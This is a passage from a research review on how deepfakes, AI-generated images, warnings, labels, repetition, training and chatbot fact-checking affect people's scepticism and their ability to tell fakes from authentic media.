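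This kind of adaptation also requires people to sense how many items are false. They can do that with headlines, which they judge fairly well, but it would be much harder with AI images, which many people can barely tell from photographs. How readily they accept a picture as real is therefore more likely to depend on what they hear about fakes than on the fakes they see.

### Deepfakes and disclosed AI video

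The evidence on video is more direct, but it comes from smaller or narrower experiments. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) had 100 people watch short videos. One group first watched videos that were clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while a control group watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The people who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, less confidence in their own judgement and feeling less socially connected.

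These people's doubt can't have come from being fooled, because nobody had deceived them. They doubted authentic videos, which could be the start of blanket distrust, but the second phase contained no fakes, so the experiment couldn't show whether they had instead become better at spotting them. Either change could have led people to report more doubt. With about 50 people in each group, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

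Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, tested what happens when people learn that they have fallen for a fake. They gave 951 German participants either an authentic item or a deepfake, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. They asked how credible participants found the media before and after telling them whether the item was real. Credibility dropped in all three formats among those given a deepfake, but not among those given an authentic item. Participants' confidence that they could tell real from fake fell in both groups, so hearing about deepfakes seems to have been enough to lower it.

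Each person encountered only one item, so the study can't show whether anyone became better at detecting fakes. The drop in credibility is a shift towards doubt, and it was measured immediately after the reveal, when the effect was probably strongest.

Weikmann and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues found falling confidence, whereas Altay and colleagues found growing overconfidence. People who learn that a convincing video was fake have just seen their own judgement fail, while people who reject a dozen dubious headlines may feel that they have done well. If so, crude fakes make people overconfident and good fakes make them unsure, but neither makes them more accurate.

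Two earlier experiments are often cited as evidence that deepfakes damage belief in authentic information, including in *Can deepfakes manipulate us*, a review of deepfake research. In one, published in 2020, 2,005 British people watched a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump, which the website BuzzFeed had made with the comedian Jordan Peele as a public warning. Some saw the whole film, which reveals that the video is fake, and others saw only a clip from before the reveal. About one in six believed that Obama had said it, whichever version they saw. But 35% to 37% of those who saw a clip were unsure, against 27.5% of those who saw the whole film.

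People who were unsure then reported slightly less trust in news on social media. The researchers estimated that the clips, by creating this uncertainty, lowered trust by only 0.015 points on a four-point scale. Every group in the experiment saw a deepfake, and nobody was asked to judge an authentic video. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a deepfake confuses more people than it convinces, but provides very little evidence about discernment or the criterion.

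In the other experiment, conducted in India, Ahmed, Wang and Bee (2023, *Adjusting news accuracy perceptions after deepfakes exposure*) showed people either a malicious deepfake of a person in the news or an informational video featuring the same person. Those who saw the deepfake lowered their earlier ratings of how accurate news about that person was, and people with greater cognitive ability did so just as much. This looks like doubt spreading from a fake to authentic news, but it could also be ordinary deception, if viewers believed the deepfake and downgraded the earlier news because it no longer fitted their view of the person.

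### Warnings about deepfakes

Far more people hear about deepfakes than fall for a famous one, so warnings may matter more than the fakes themselves. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports the best-known test of such warnings, two online experiments run in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the authentic recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. The warning didn't mention the video itself.

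Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the authentic recording, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People couldn't tell the recording from the deepfake with or without the warning. The warning only made them more inclined to call either video a deepfake.

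This was a hard test of discernment because the researchers had put the actor's own face back onto the same speech, so the content gave viewers no clues. The second experiment used a real politician and only authentic footage. In a 2002 debate, Mitt Romney, a Republican, had promised to protect a woman's right to choose. Ternovski and colleagues showed this clip to 1,925 people who knew Romney's party. Among those given the warning, 34.6% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those not given it. This was a small shift of 0.26 points on the agreement scale, or 0.2 standard deviations.

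The doubt also affected what people believed about Romney. Those who had seen the warning were 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that he had ever supported women's access to abortion, although he had, and the video should have taught them this.

The warning appeared directly above the clip, though, so some people probably took it as a hint about that video. Someone who hears about deepfakes on the evening news and sees a politician's speech two days later gets no such hint.

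In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to what the news provides. They showed 897 Canadian adults short videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and Midjourney to make either political disinformation or art, with no tips on spotting fakes. Participants then sorted online news into true and false. The videos made them call more of it false, but they were no better at telling true from false on d′-style measures. Again only the criterion moved, this time with a warning that wasn't attached to the items people judged.

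Some misinformation researchers count a warning as successful if it widens the gap between people's average ratings of true and false news. Tulin and colleagues point out that the gap can widen while belief in both falls, as long as belief in true news falls less. They use a measure from signal detection theory that doesn't count this as an improvement. Whether training people to spot fakes appears to work can therefore depend on which measure a study uses.

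General warnings don't always have this effect. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone admitting to wrongdoing. A general warning that deepfakes exist didn't make them more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it did make them think the person less guilty. Asking people "is this fake?" may therefore miss some of the doubt that a warning creates. Ternovski and colleagues also thought the backlash might weaken as people got used to deepfakes, which were uncommon in politics at the time of their experiments.

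A warning can also direct doubt towards a particular kind of source. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (Thorson, 2024) found that most news coverage of misinformation explicitly blames social media. In two experiments, reading such coverage made people trust news on social media less and print news more. If false news is more common on social media, this shift made their trust better calibrated, at least by type of source. The Canadian and American warnings did not blame a particular kind of source, and people doubted whatever they saw next.

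### Labels that make other pictures look more authentic

Labels on AI content can push belief in the opposite direction from warnings. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 invented posts in April 2025. Six had authentic news photographs and six had AI-made or AI-altered images. For some participants, three of the six AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated how likely the events were to have happened.

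The labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. Viewers seem to have reasoned that an unlabelled image had passed some kind of check. But half of the AI images had no label, so belief also rose for those fakes, as well as for authentic photographs.

This seems to contradict Wolf and colleagues, whose participants doubted authentic videos more after watching disclosed AI ones, but the two set-ups taught people different things. In the German feed, labelled and unlabelled posts appeared side by side, so people could learn something from a missing label. In the video experiment, people watched a series of AI videos and then a series of human-made ones, so they mainly learned how realistic AI video looks. On actual platforms, where only some AI content is labelled, people could learn either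 lesson, and it isn't clear which one they do.

### Why familiar fakes gain

Repetition changes how people treat a single item, unlike warnings and labels, which change how they treat whole categories of content. In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images* (Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues, 2026), people saw a set of authentic and AI-generated images. They then saw some of these again, mixed with new ones, and judged whether each depicted something real. They found the repeated images more credible than the new ones, whether authentic or AI-generated, across many kinds of image.

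Psychologists have long known that repeating a statement makes it more believable. According to Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media*, the study was the first to show this effect for images. Familiar things feel right, and people seem to take that feeling as a sign of truth. Repetition made both real and AI-generated images more believable, so it didn't help people tell them apart.

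A person can become more doubtful in general and still more likely to believe a particular fake they have seen before. In signal detection terms, doubt raises the cut-off that every item has to clear, while familiarity raises the score of one item. People in the picture test accepted 80% of authentic pictures and 42% of AI-generated ones. If alarming news about deepfakes raised their cut-off by 0.3 standard deviations, they would accept 71% of authentic pictures and 31% of AI-generated ones. If seeing an AI-generated picture several times also raised its score by 0.4 standard deviations, they would accept that picture 46% of the time, compared with 42% before the news.

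In this example the warier audience rejects more authentic pictures that it hasn't seen before, such as a bystander's only photograph of an event, but believes the widely shared fake. Someone spreading a fake can repeat it as often as they like, but a newspaper rarely has a reason to show the same authentic photograph repeatedly. If fakes do get repeated more often, familiarity also lowers discernment. In the example, familiar fakes and new authentic pictures are only 0.64 standard deviations apart, instead of the usual 1.04.

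Tel Aviv University also reports that repetition had a stronger effect on sceptical participants, who generally gave images lower ratings, and suggests that cautious people might rely more on familiarity. The effect could also be stronger simply because low ratings have more room to rise. If familiarity adds the same 0.4 to everyone's impression, a person who accepts half of the images will accept about 66% of the familiar ones, a gain of 16 percentage points, while a person who accepts 80% will accept 89%, a gain of nine. Under either explanation, scepticism doesn't protect people from a fake they keep seeing.

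Familiarity probably doesn't make every fake believable. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in two countries in which viewers largely saw through deepfakes that completely contradicted the public image of the people they showed.

### From one sitting to years of scrolling

Most of these experiments measured belief within minutes of the fake or the warning, in people who had agreed to look at whatever they were shown. Because participants were randomly assigned to see them, the results show that fakes and warnings can cause doubt. They are much weaker evidence of how far doubt will have spread after five years of scrolling through feeds.

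The share of fake news in laboratory studies may affect their results. *The news we use* found that 35.8% of studies showed people real and fake news in equal numbers, and only 8.1% showed more real than fake. Outside the laboratory, fake news may be under 1% of what people consume. If people adapt to a feed as quickly as Orchinik's participants did, seeing equal numbers of real and fake headlines will make them more suspicious. This could explain some of the baseline doubt that Pfänder and Altay measured.

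*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes* (2026), which reports an eye-tracking experiment, concludes that people watch differently as soon as they know a video could be fake. Someone watching clips on a train is probably less suspicious and less attentive than the same person in an experiment about AI video.

Doubt from a single warning may not last. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports an experiment in which about 415 people judged the same invented headlines in two sessions. Warnings helped them briefly, but their political bias then returned. Ternovski and colleagues left open how quickly the effect of their own warning would fade. They also raised the possibility that people who repeatedly hear about deepfakes in the news could become more doubtful than people warned once in an experiment.

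The effect of repetition has been tested over a longer period, though on truth judgements rather than AI images. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) followed 113 people in one experiment and 430 in another through five sessions over 33 days. Repetition made information more believable, and differences between people in how strongly it swayed them were stable, like a personality trait. A repeated fake may therefore gain credibility while the doubt from any one warning wears off.

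Surveys cover longer periods than experiments but can't show what caused what. *Misinformation in action* combined repeated surveys with records of people's online behaviour. People who had encountered more fake news trusted mainstream media less, whichever party they supported. That agrees with the headline experiments, but people who already distrust mainstream media may also seek out the sites that publish fake news. But among moderates and conservatives, those who had encountered more fake news had more confidence in political institutions, at a time when their side was in power.

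Altay, in *Who is concerned about online false news and why*, analysed survey answers from 509,797 people in 46 countries between 2018 and 2023 and found that concern had stayed stable in most of them. Coverage of fakes grew over those six years, so concern should have risen steadily if each alarming story added a little lasting doubt, as adding up the laboratory effects would predict. However, worry about false news is different from disbelief in authentic content, and the surveys stop before realistic AI video became cheap.

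## Whether people get better at telling fakes from authentic content

People can worry more about fakes without getting better at spotting them. Improvement would mean a higher d′, which measures how well people distinguish fakes from authentic content. In several recent studies that asked people to tell AI images from photographs, accuracy ranged from little better than guessing to 85%.

### Why test scores disagree

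The highest score, an average of 85.2% correct, comes from a web game described in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged whether 20 faces were real or AI-generated. Ten were photographs, and ten were portraits that ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 had made in July 2025.

In December 2025, midway through Kim and Kim's experiment, Pavão reported that 165 participants averaged 54%. A third result falls between the two. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people without forensic training pictures of the kind found in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. The participants were right 64.8% of the time.

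| Test | Generators | Pictures | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | Faces | 85% |
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux.1 and others | Everyday scenes | 69% |
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux.1 | War, disasters, politics and similar | 60% |
| Tan and colleagues | Six, from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and others | Evidence in disputes | 65% |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7 | Men and women in ordinary settings | 54% |

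Most of the disagreement probably comes from which images were tested. Tan and colleagues' participants recognised 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus as fake, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They accepted 64% of the authentic photographs as real. They would have scored about 79% (d′ = 1.84) if the fakes had all come from Alibaba's generator, and about 56% (d′ = 0.33) if they had all come from Google's. Kim and Kim found a smaller gap between generators, with people on phones recognising 88% of the Imagen 3 portraits and 80% of the ChatGPT ones.

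How well people spot AI images also depends on whether somebody has picked out the best ones. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result, reasoning that people who post AI pictures do the same. Tan and colleagues kept whatever each generator produced. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such choices with 599 images and answers from 50,444 people. The AI images came from 2024 generators. Accuracy depended on whether a person had selected the images, how complex the scene was, which flaws an image contained and how long people could look at it.

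The tasks also differed in smaller ways. Kim and Kim's players began with four practice faces and learned the right answers to those. Pavão found that quick answers were close to guesses and slower ones were more accurate. Tan and colleagues found the reverse, with accuracy falling from 72% among the fastest fifth of answers to 61% among the slowest. People may take longer because they are careful or because the picture is hard, and neither study can separate the two. Kamali and colleagues assigned viewing times at random, so their result is better evidence that time itself matters.

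Differences between the samples explain less of the 31-point gap in scores. Kim and Kim recruited players through online communities and social media, and Pavão recruited mainly through personal and professional networks. Both methods probably attracted people already interested in AI.

### What progress would look like

Kim and Kim say that the 85% result in their experiment doesn't show that people have improved. Earlier tests of AI-made faces often found that untrained people performed close to chance, but many of those tests used StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. Kim and Kim suggest that growing exposure to AI images may have helped, but establishing that would require repeating a test over time.

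No team seems to have published such a series for several years running. A good one would need a fixed set of images, reused every year, to show whether people themselves are changing, and a fresh set from the latest generators to show whether they are keeping up. If, for example, scores rose from 60% to 75% on the fixed set and fell from 60% to 55% on the fresh set, people would have become better judges but would still be wrong more often about new images.

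The nearest substitute is to test the same people on older and newer generators. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on faces from StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 (2021), GRAM-HD (2023), Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) and the image generator in GPT-5 (2025). Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but fakes from newer generators were not always harder to spot. This is a little surprising, because generators have become more capable since 2020. One possible reason is that general-purpose generators produce faces with a recognisable look. The cues that Kim and Kim's players reported most often were a painting-like appearance, texture and gut feeling. Phone users who named texture scored four points higher than similar people who didn't.

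Fakes from some generators are easier to spot than fakes from others, so it is hard to draw a single trend line for people's ability to detect them. People would seem to improve in a year when most fakes came from an easy generator, then seem to get worse if forgers switched to a harder one, even if their skill had not changed.

### Age, phones and familiarity with AI

An average can also hide large differences between people. In Kim and Kim's test, scores were 0.61 percentage points lower on phones and 0.23 points lower on computers for each additional year of age. At that rate, a 60-year-old would score about 21 points below a 25-year-old on a phone and about eight points below on a computer. Women in their 60s who used phones scored 16 points below men of the same age, a gap that didn't appear on computers.

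These figures compare people of different ages in a single test, so they don't show that anyone loses the skill with age. They also don't show that small screens cause the problem. People chose their own device, only 334 of the 1,664 used a computer, and few of those were older. People in their 60s who play an online game on a computer may be unusually comfortable with technology.

The age gap was also wider for the harder generator. On phones, accuracy fell by 0.76 points per year of age for the ChatGPT portraits and by 0.48 for the Imagen 3 ones. If that pattern holds for other generators, better fakes will reduce older viewers' accuracy most, but two generators aren't enough to settle it.

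The most obvious way audiences might adapt without teaching is by becoming familiar with AI. People who said they came across AI media more often scored higher, with a correlation of 0.25 on phones and 0.13 on computers. However, people who are good at spotting AI images may also notice more of them, and so report more exposure. Exposure accounted for only about 5% of the age gap among phone users, while confidence in spotting AI accounted for about 17%. People reported their confidence after the test, so it may partly have reflected how well they felt they had done.

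In Tulin and colleagues' study, Canadian participants who already knew about generative AI called fewer news items false, whether the items were true or not, so they were less suspicious but no better at telling true items from false ones.

Practice without teaching doesn't seem to help much either. Some of Pavão's users played more than once, but the average score was 53.8% over all 233 sessions and 53.3% over first sessions alone. Tan and colleagues' participants got 63% of their first five pictures right and 64% of their last five. A feed gives people even less to learn from than a test does, because someone who scrolls past a good fake usually never finds out it was fake.

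### What a few examples can teach

The clearest short-term gain comes from Li and colleagues' picture test. Its scores of 80% correct for authentic everyday photographs and 58% for AI images are averages over two rounds, with a short lesson in between. In each round, a person judged 120 pictures, half of them AI-made. A third of the 120 were originals. Another third had been shared several times on platforms such as WhatsApp, Facebook and X, which compress images and blur detail. The rest were scans or photographs of a printout, a screen or a projection. The lesson showed two more pictures in all three conditions.

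| Group | AI images recognised, before → after | Real photos accepted, before → after | d′, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 51% → 65% | 79% → 81% | 0.84 → 1.28 |
| War, disasters, politics and similar | 33% → 46% | 76% → 83% | 0.27 → 0.85 |

Both groups recognised more fakes and also accepted more authentic photographs, which suspicion alone can't explain. The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages, but the rise in both groups is large. After the lesson, they still leaned towards calling pictures real.

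For everyday scenes, nearly all of the gain came from images that had been shared, scanned or rephotographed. People recognised 65% of the original AI images before the lesson and 66% after it. The figure rose from 47% to 66% for shared images and from 42% to 63% for scanned or rephotographed ones. People seem to have learned what a fake looks like after compression or rephotographing, rather than something new about fakes in general. That is useful because the pictures people see online have usually been compressed.

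However, no group took both rounds without the lesson, so some of the improvement may come from having already judged 120 pictures. The participants sat in a quiet room with a 4K display and no time limit, so somebody glancing at a phone would probably gain less.

### Teaching people to look for flaws

In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested whether short lessons help people tell AI images from photographs, and whether any improvement lasts. They assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five lessons or to an untrained comparison group. Everyone then judged five photographs and ten AI images, and judged a new set two weeks later.

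One lesson gave a written description of common errors in AI-generated images, such as merged fingers, glossy skin, floating objects, wrong shadows and implausible situations. Another added an example picture of each error. A third used the same examples in a game where people had to find the error. The fourth gave people ten pictures to judge and told them after each one whether they were right, and the fifth explained how image generators work.

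The untrained group recognised 61.3% of the AI images. The written tips raised this to 68.8% and the illustrated tips to 74.3%. The other three lessons made no significant difference, and people who were only told the correct answers for ten pictures did slightly worse than the untrained group, at 60%.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of authentic pictures, but their data do not settle this. The untrained group accepted 84% of the photographs and the group with illustrated tips accepted 80%. The statistical test for "no meaningful change" was inconclusive, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to nine points. The group averages suggest that the illustrated tips made people slightly better at telling fakes from photographs (d′ rose from about 1.28 to 1.49) and also more inclined to say "fake" (the criterion moved by about 0.26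 towards doubt). The criterion shift alone would have produced more than nine of the 13 points gained in detecting fakes.

After two weeks, none of the lessons had a significant advantage over no training. The group with illustrated tips still recognised 68.4% of fakes, against 63.5% in the untrained group, but with only about 130 people left in each group, a five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

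Guo and colleagues trained people to spot flaws in AI-made faces, with either a general lesson or one about a particular generator. Training improved accuracy in most conditions, and the generator-specific lessons generally helped more. Accuracy showed no significant decline when 342 of the participants were tested five months later.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a moderate amount of forgetting would fit both. Geissler and colleagues tested whether trained people still did better than untrained people and couldn't establish that they did, while Guo and colleagues tested whether trained people had got worse since their training and couldn't establish that they had. Guo and colleagues also taught people only about faces, while Geissler and colleagues' tips had to cover every kind of picture. The specific lessons are hard to apply in practice, though, because a person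 looking at a face online rarely knows which generator might have made it.

### Warnings and inoculation

Some training tries to make people more alert in general instead of teaching them to spot visual signs of fakery, as Tulin and colleagues' explainer videos did. Participants showed little discernment without training (d′ = 0.12), and the group that watched the video about political disinformation had a d′ of 0.14. That video raised the odds of calling an item false by about 16%, including for true items. The video about art had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

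Older methods unrelated to AI have the same side effect. Tulin and colleagues cite experiments that researchers ran in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in 2022 on fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most versions made people more sceptical of true claims, and many also lowered belief in false ones. In Hong Kong the effects were too small to establish. When researchers retested the American participants a week later, the added scepticism towards both true and false claims had disappeared.

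Inoculation is a more ambitious kind of warning. Like a vaccine, it gives people a weak dose of a manipulation and explains the trick, so that they resist stronger versions later. Geissler and colleagues review this work and note that most of it concerns written misinformation. Some results with pictures are encouraging. In one experiment, explaining how someone had manipulated an image made people less likely to believe its message. But Geissler and colleagues doubt that knowing the tactics is enough to detect a deepfake. Someone who knows that forgers like to invent scandals about politicians will sensibly be wary of a scandalous video, but still won't be able to tell from the picture whether it is authentic.

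Inoculation against political deepfakes might therefore make people more wary of a certain type of story without making them better at spotting fakes. Its value would depend on how many stories of that type are false. If most are true, inoculated viewers would mainly learn to doubt authentic scandals, so a proper test has to include them.

### Help from an AI assistant

Unlike a general lesson, a chatbot can give people answers, evidence and explanations about the specific item they are looking at. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people learn from this. In each of three sessions over four weeks, 67 people first judged illustrated news headlines on their own. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and could search the web, and finally judged new items without it.

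While people had the chatbot's help, their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. When they were wrong at the start, they changed their minds in 81% of the conversations. But this didn't make them better on their own. In week four, their accuracy on new items straight after the conversations was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, also fell by 6.8 points over the month, though that could be due to chance.

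Accuracy on fabricated items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news stayed roughly the same. These people therefore accepted more fakes without accepting more authentic news, a pattern that neither blanket distrust nor learning would produce. Perhaps they had come to rely on the chatbot to flag fakes.

The evidence for harm is fairly weak, however. No comparison group took the same tests for a month without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. Each person judged only four new items after each conversation session, two of them fake. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten more. The finding that a month of being corrected built no lasting skill is better supported. Before the study began, Rani and colleagues removed the items that their system misjudged, so participants had a more reliable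 assistant than they would have outside the study.

The way the chatbot talked may matter. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to be better at recognising fakes before receiving help, and people whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. These are correlations from a small sample, and the chatbot may have questioned people differently depending on how they were doing. Still, they suggest it is worth testing a chatbot that makes people work out the answer before it confirms it.

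### Why skill may not carry over to the next generator

Even a lesson that people remember perfectly can go out of date. Most visual training teaches people to find flaws, and generators differ in the flaws they produce. To design their lessons, Guo and colleagues listed the visible errors in 100 faces from each of their five generators:

| Flaw | StyleGAN3 (2021) | GRAM-HD (2023) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
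|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 20–50% | 20–50% | None | None |
| Hair merging into skin | Over 50% | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Overly smooth skin | None | None | Over 50% | 1–20% |
| Odd patterns in the skin | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | None |

A viewer who learned from GRAM-HD faces to count teeth would find nothing wrong with the teeth in a GPT-5 face. Someone who learned from Stable Diffusion to look for smooth skin would miss most GPT-5 faces. The comparison is imperfect because a different person labelled each generator's images, though one of the researchers reviewed all the labels. But the differences are large, and some of the flaws don't appear in the newest generator's images.

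An outdated cue can be worse than no cue, because its absence reassures people. Suppose that 20 of every 100 pictures are fakes, that half of the fakes show mangled hands, and that no authentic picture does. A viewer who rejects every picture with mangled hands is left with 90 pictures, ten of them fakes, so each has about an 11% chance of being fake. If a new generator then draws hands properly in all the fakes, all 100 pictures pass the check. The viewer still believes the risk is 11%, but it is now 20%, the same as for someone who never looked at hands.

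Lessons in spotting fakes can become outdated even if forgers know nothing about them, because developers remove visible flaws that their customers dislike. The flaws that teachers find easiest to explain, such as extra fingers, are also the easiest for customers to notice. Geissler and colleagues based their tips on the same five kinds of error that Kamali and colleagues found in images from 2024, and tested the tips partly on images from DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. They showed that the tips worked on the test images, but not that they would work on the images people see today.

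Some cues that an image is fake should last longer than others. A scene that breaks the rules of a culture, or a news picture of an event that nobody else has photographed, can look suspicious even when the generator draws hands well. But judging these cues takes knowledge about the world rather than a trained eye, and viewers who lack that knowledge have to look it up.

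## Whether people check more, and what they check against

Verification means checking an item against evidence that a faker doesn't control, for example by searching for the original photograph, reading a broadcaster's report or calling the speaker back. Someone who zooms in on a picture or replays a voice message is still judging the item by what its maker put into it.

People who listen closely to good synthetic speech still detect very little of it. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, gave 47 Americans 20 speech clips each, let them replay the clips as often as they liked, and asked them to mark anything that sounded artificial. Participants spent more time on synthetic clips than on authentic ones, but they marked only 8.3% of the speech in fully synthetic clips. Their average confidence in their answers was about 72%.

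Outside checks work better, but how well depends on the type of fake. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems, not people, on 222 doctored videos chosen because leading models couldn't detect the manipulation by looking. Each system could search the web for related footage and had to explain what was false. The best one found 82% to 99% of the false points in videos that spliced together real footage from several sources. It found only 11% to 17% where AI had swapped a face or added a scene or an object, and a common error was mistaking AI-made material for ordinary editing. A search can turn up the original of an old war clip with a new caption, but a fully generated clip has no original, so the searcher has to notice that no reliable outlet is reporting the event.

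### Where people say they would go

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked people in its 2025 survey how they would usually check important online news that they suspected was false. Trusted news outlets were named by 38%, official sources by 35%, search engines by 33%, fact-checkers by 25% and social media by 14% (*Overview and key findings*, 2025). Most people named two or more. The institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports that 13% didn't know what they would do.

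All these figures are self-reported, and the institute warns that many people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check. Respondents said where they go once they have decided to check, so their answers don't show how often they decide to, and a single year's answers can't show whether people check more than they used to.

The survey is more useful for comparing groups. People aged 18 to 34 named news outlets and official sources about as often as older people did, but were much more likely to add social media, other users' comments and AI chatbots. People with little formal education were less likely to name any of the four leading options. Of the fifth of respondents who couldn't place themselves politically, 29% didn't know how they would check.

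People who check the same item may also get different answers. In Britain, Germany and Japan, most people on both the left and the right said they would turn to the public broadcaster. In the United States, left-leaning people named CNN and right-leaning people named Fox News, so two Americans who look up the same disputed video could become more certain of opposite conclusions.

### Asking a chatbot whether it is true

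Since 2025, X users have been able to check posts publicly by tagging the chatbot Grok under them and getting a reply. "@grok is this true" was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.56 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, a figure revised from 1.67 million. That is roughly 200,000 requests a month.

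Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, took a 10% random sample of the replies addressed to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true". The sample had 47,899 replies, which implies about 240,000 a month. The habit has therefore probably grown, although the two teams defined a request differently. Not every request is a check, though, and the AI model Wack and Warren used to sort the messages classed 24% as rhetorical or as containing no question.

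Some of this growth may have replaced other checking. X has Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and rate one another's. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared Community Notes activity in the three months after Grok's launch with the trend before it. Requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell below that trend.

In Wack and Warren's sample, about 90% of the answered queries were about whether a stated claim was true, and only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic.

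Grok rated 51.4% of the doubted posts as true, counting only posts on which it gave a clear verdict. To tell how good users are at spotting false posts, we also need to know how many posts on X are false. If one in 20 were false, the posts users doubted would be about ten times as likely to be false as the average post. If half were false, their doubts would be no better than chance. Wack and Warren didn't measure the overall share of false posts, so we can't tell from their data which is closer to the truth.

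People are better equipped to catch fakes than to confirm that a post they doubt is true, because few sources other than chatbots offer confirmation. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that doubted posts in the sample were accurate, but X displayed none of them because its rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts in a database covering 39 organisations were "true". But about 74% of verdicts were "true" at Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, so the low share elsewhere probably reflects which claims fact-checkers choose.

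Evidence from outside X is thinner. Google's Gemini app lets people upload a picture and ask whether AI made it. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini looks for SynthID, an invisible mark Google puts into its own AI output, and also uses its own reasoning. By May 2026 people had used the feature 50 million times, according to a company figure in IT Brief New Zealand. By then Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, about 2,000 for every check.

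In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents said they used chatbots for news each week. A third of those, or about 3% of all respondents, said they asked chatbots to assess how reliable a source was.

### Whether people open the sources

A chatbot's answer is a better check if the person then reads its sources. The Reuters Institute found that only 4% of people across 27 markets say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% who do so from search engines.

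The 4% is a share of everyone, including the roughly nine in ten who don't use chatbots for news, so that summary is misleading. Among those who do, 42% say they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. The figure ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The Decoder reports that 44% of the chatbot users who click do so to verify facts. These are self-reports too, and people who take pride in being careful probably exaggerate.

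Grok's answers often give readers no source to open. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30% of answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. A person who reads "reports indicate this is accurate" is relying on a chatbot's word instead of a stranger's.

### How accurate the answers are

Chatbots are more reliable on claims that others have already written about than on pictures they have to judge by eye. Wack and Warren cite a comparison in which Grok's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, close to the 59.3% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, and the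 chatbots did surprisingly well. In some products, the AI summaries above search results gave more cause for caution.

Pictures are harder to check. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose AI models, without web search, on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 photographs of similar subjects. On average the models caught 52% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the photographs. The most accurate, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

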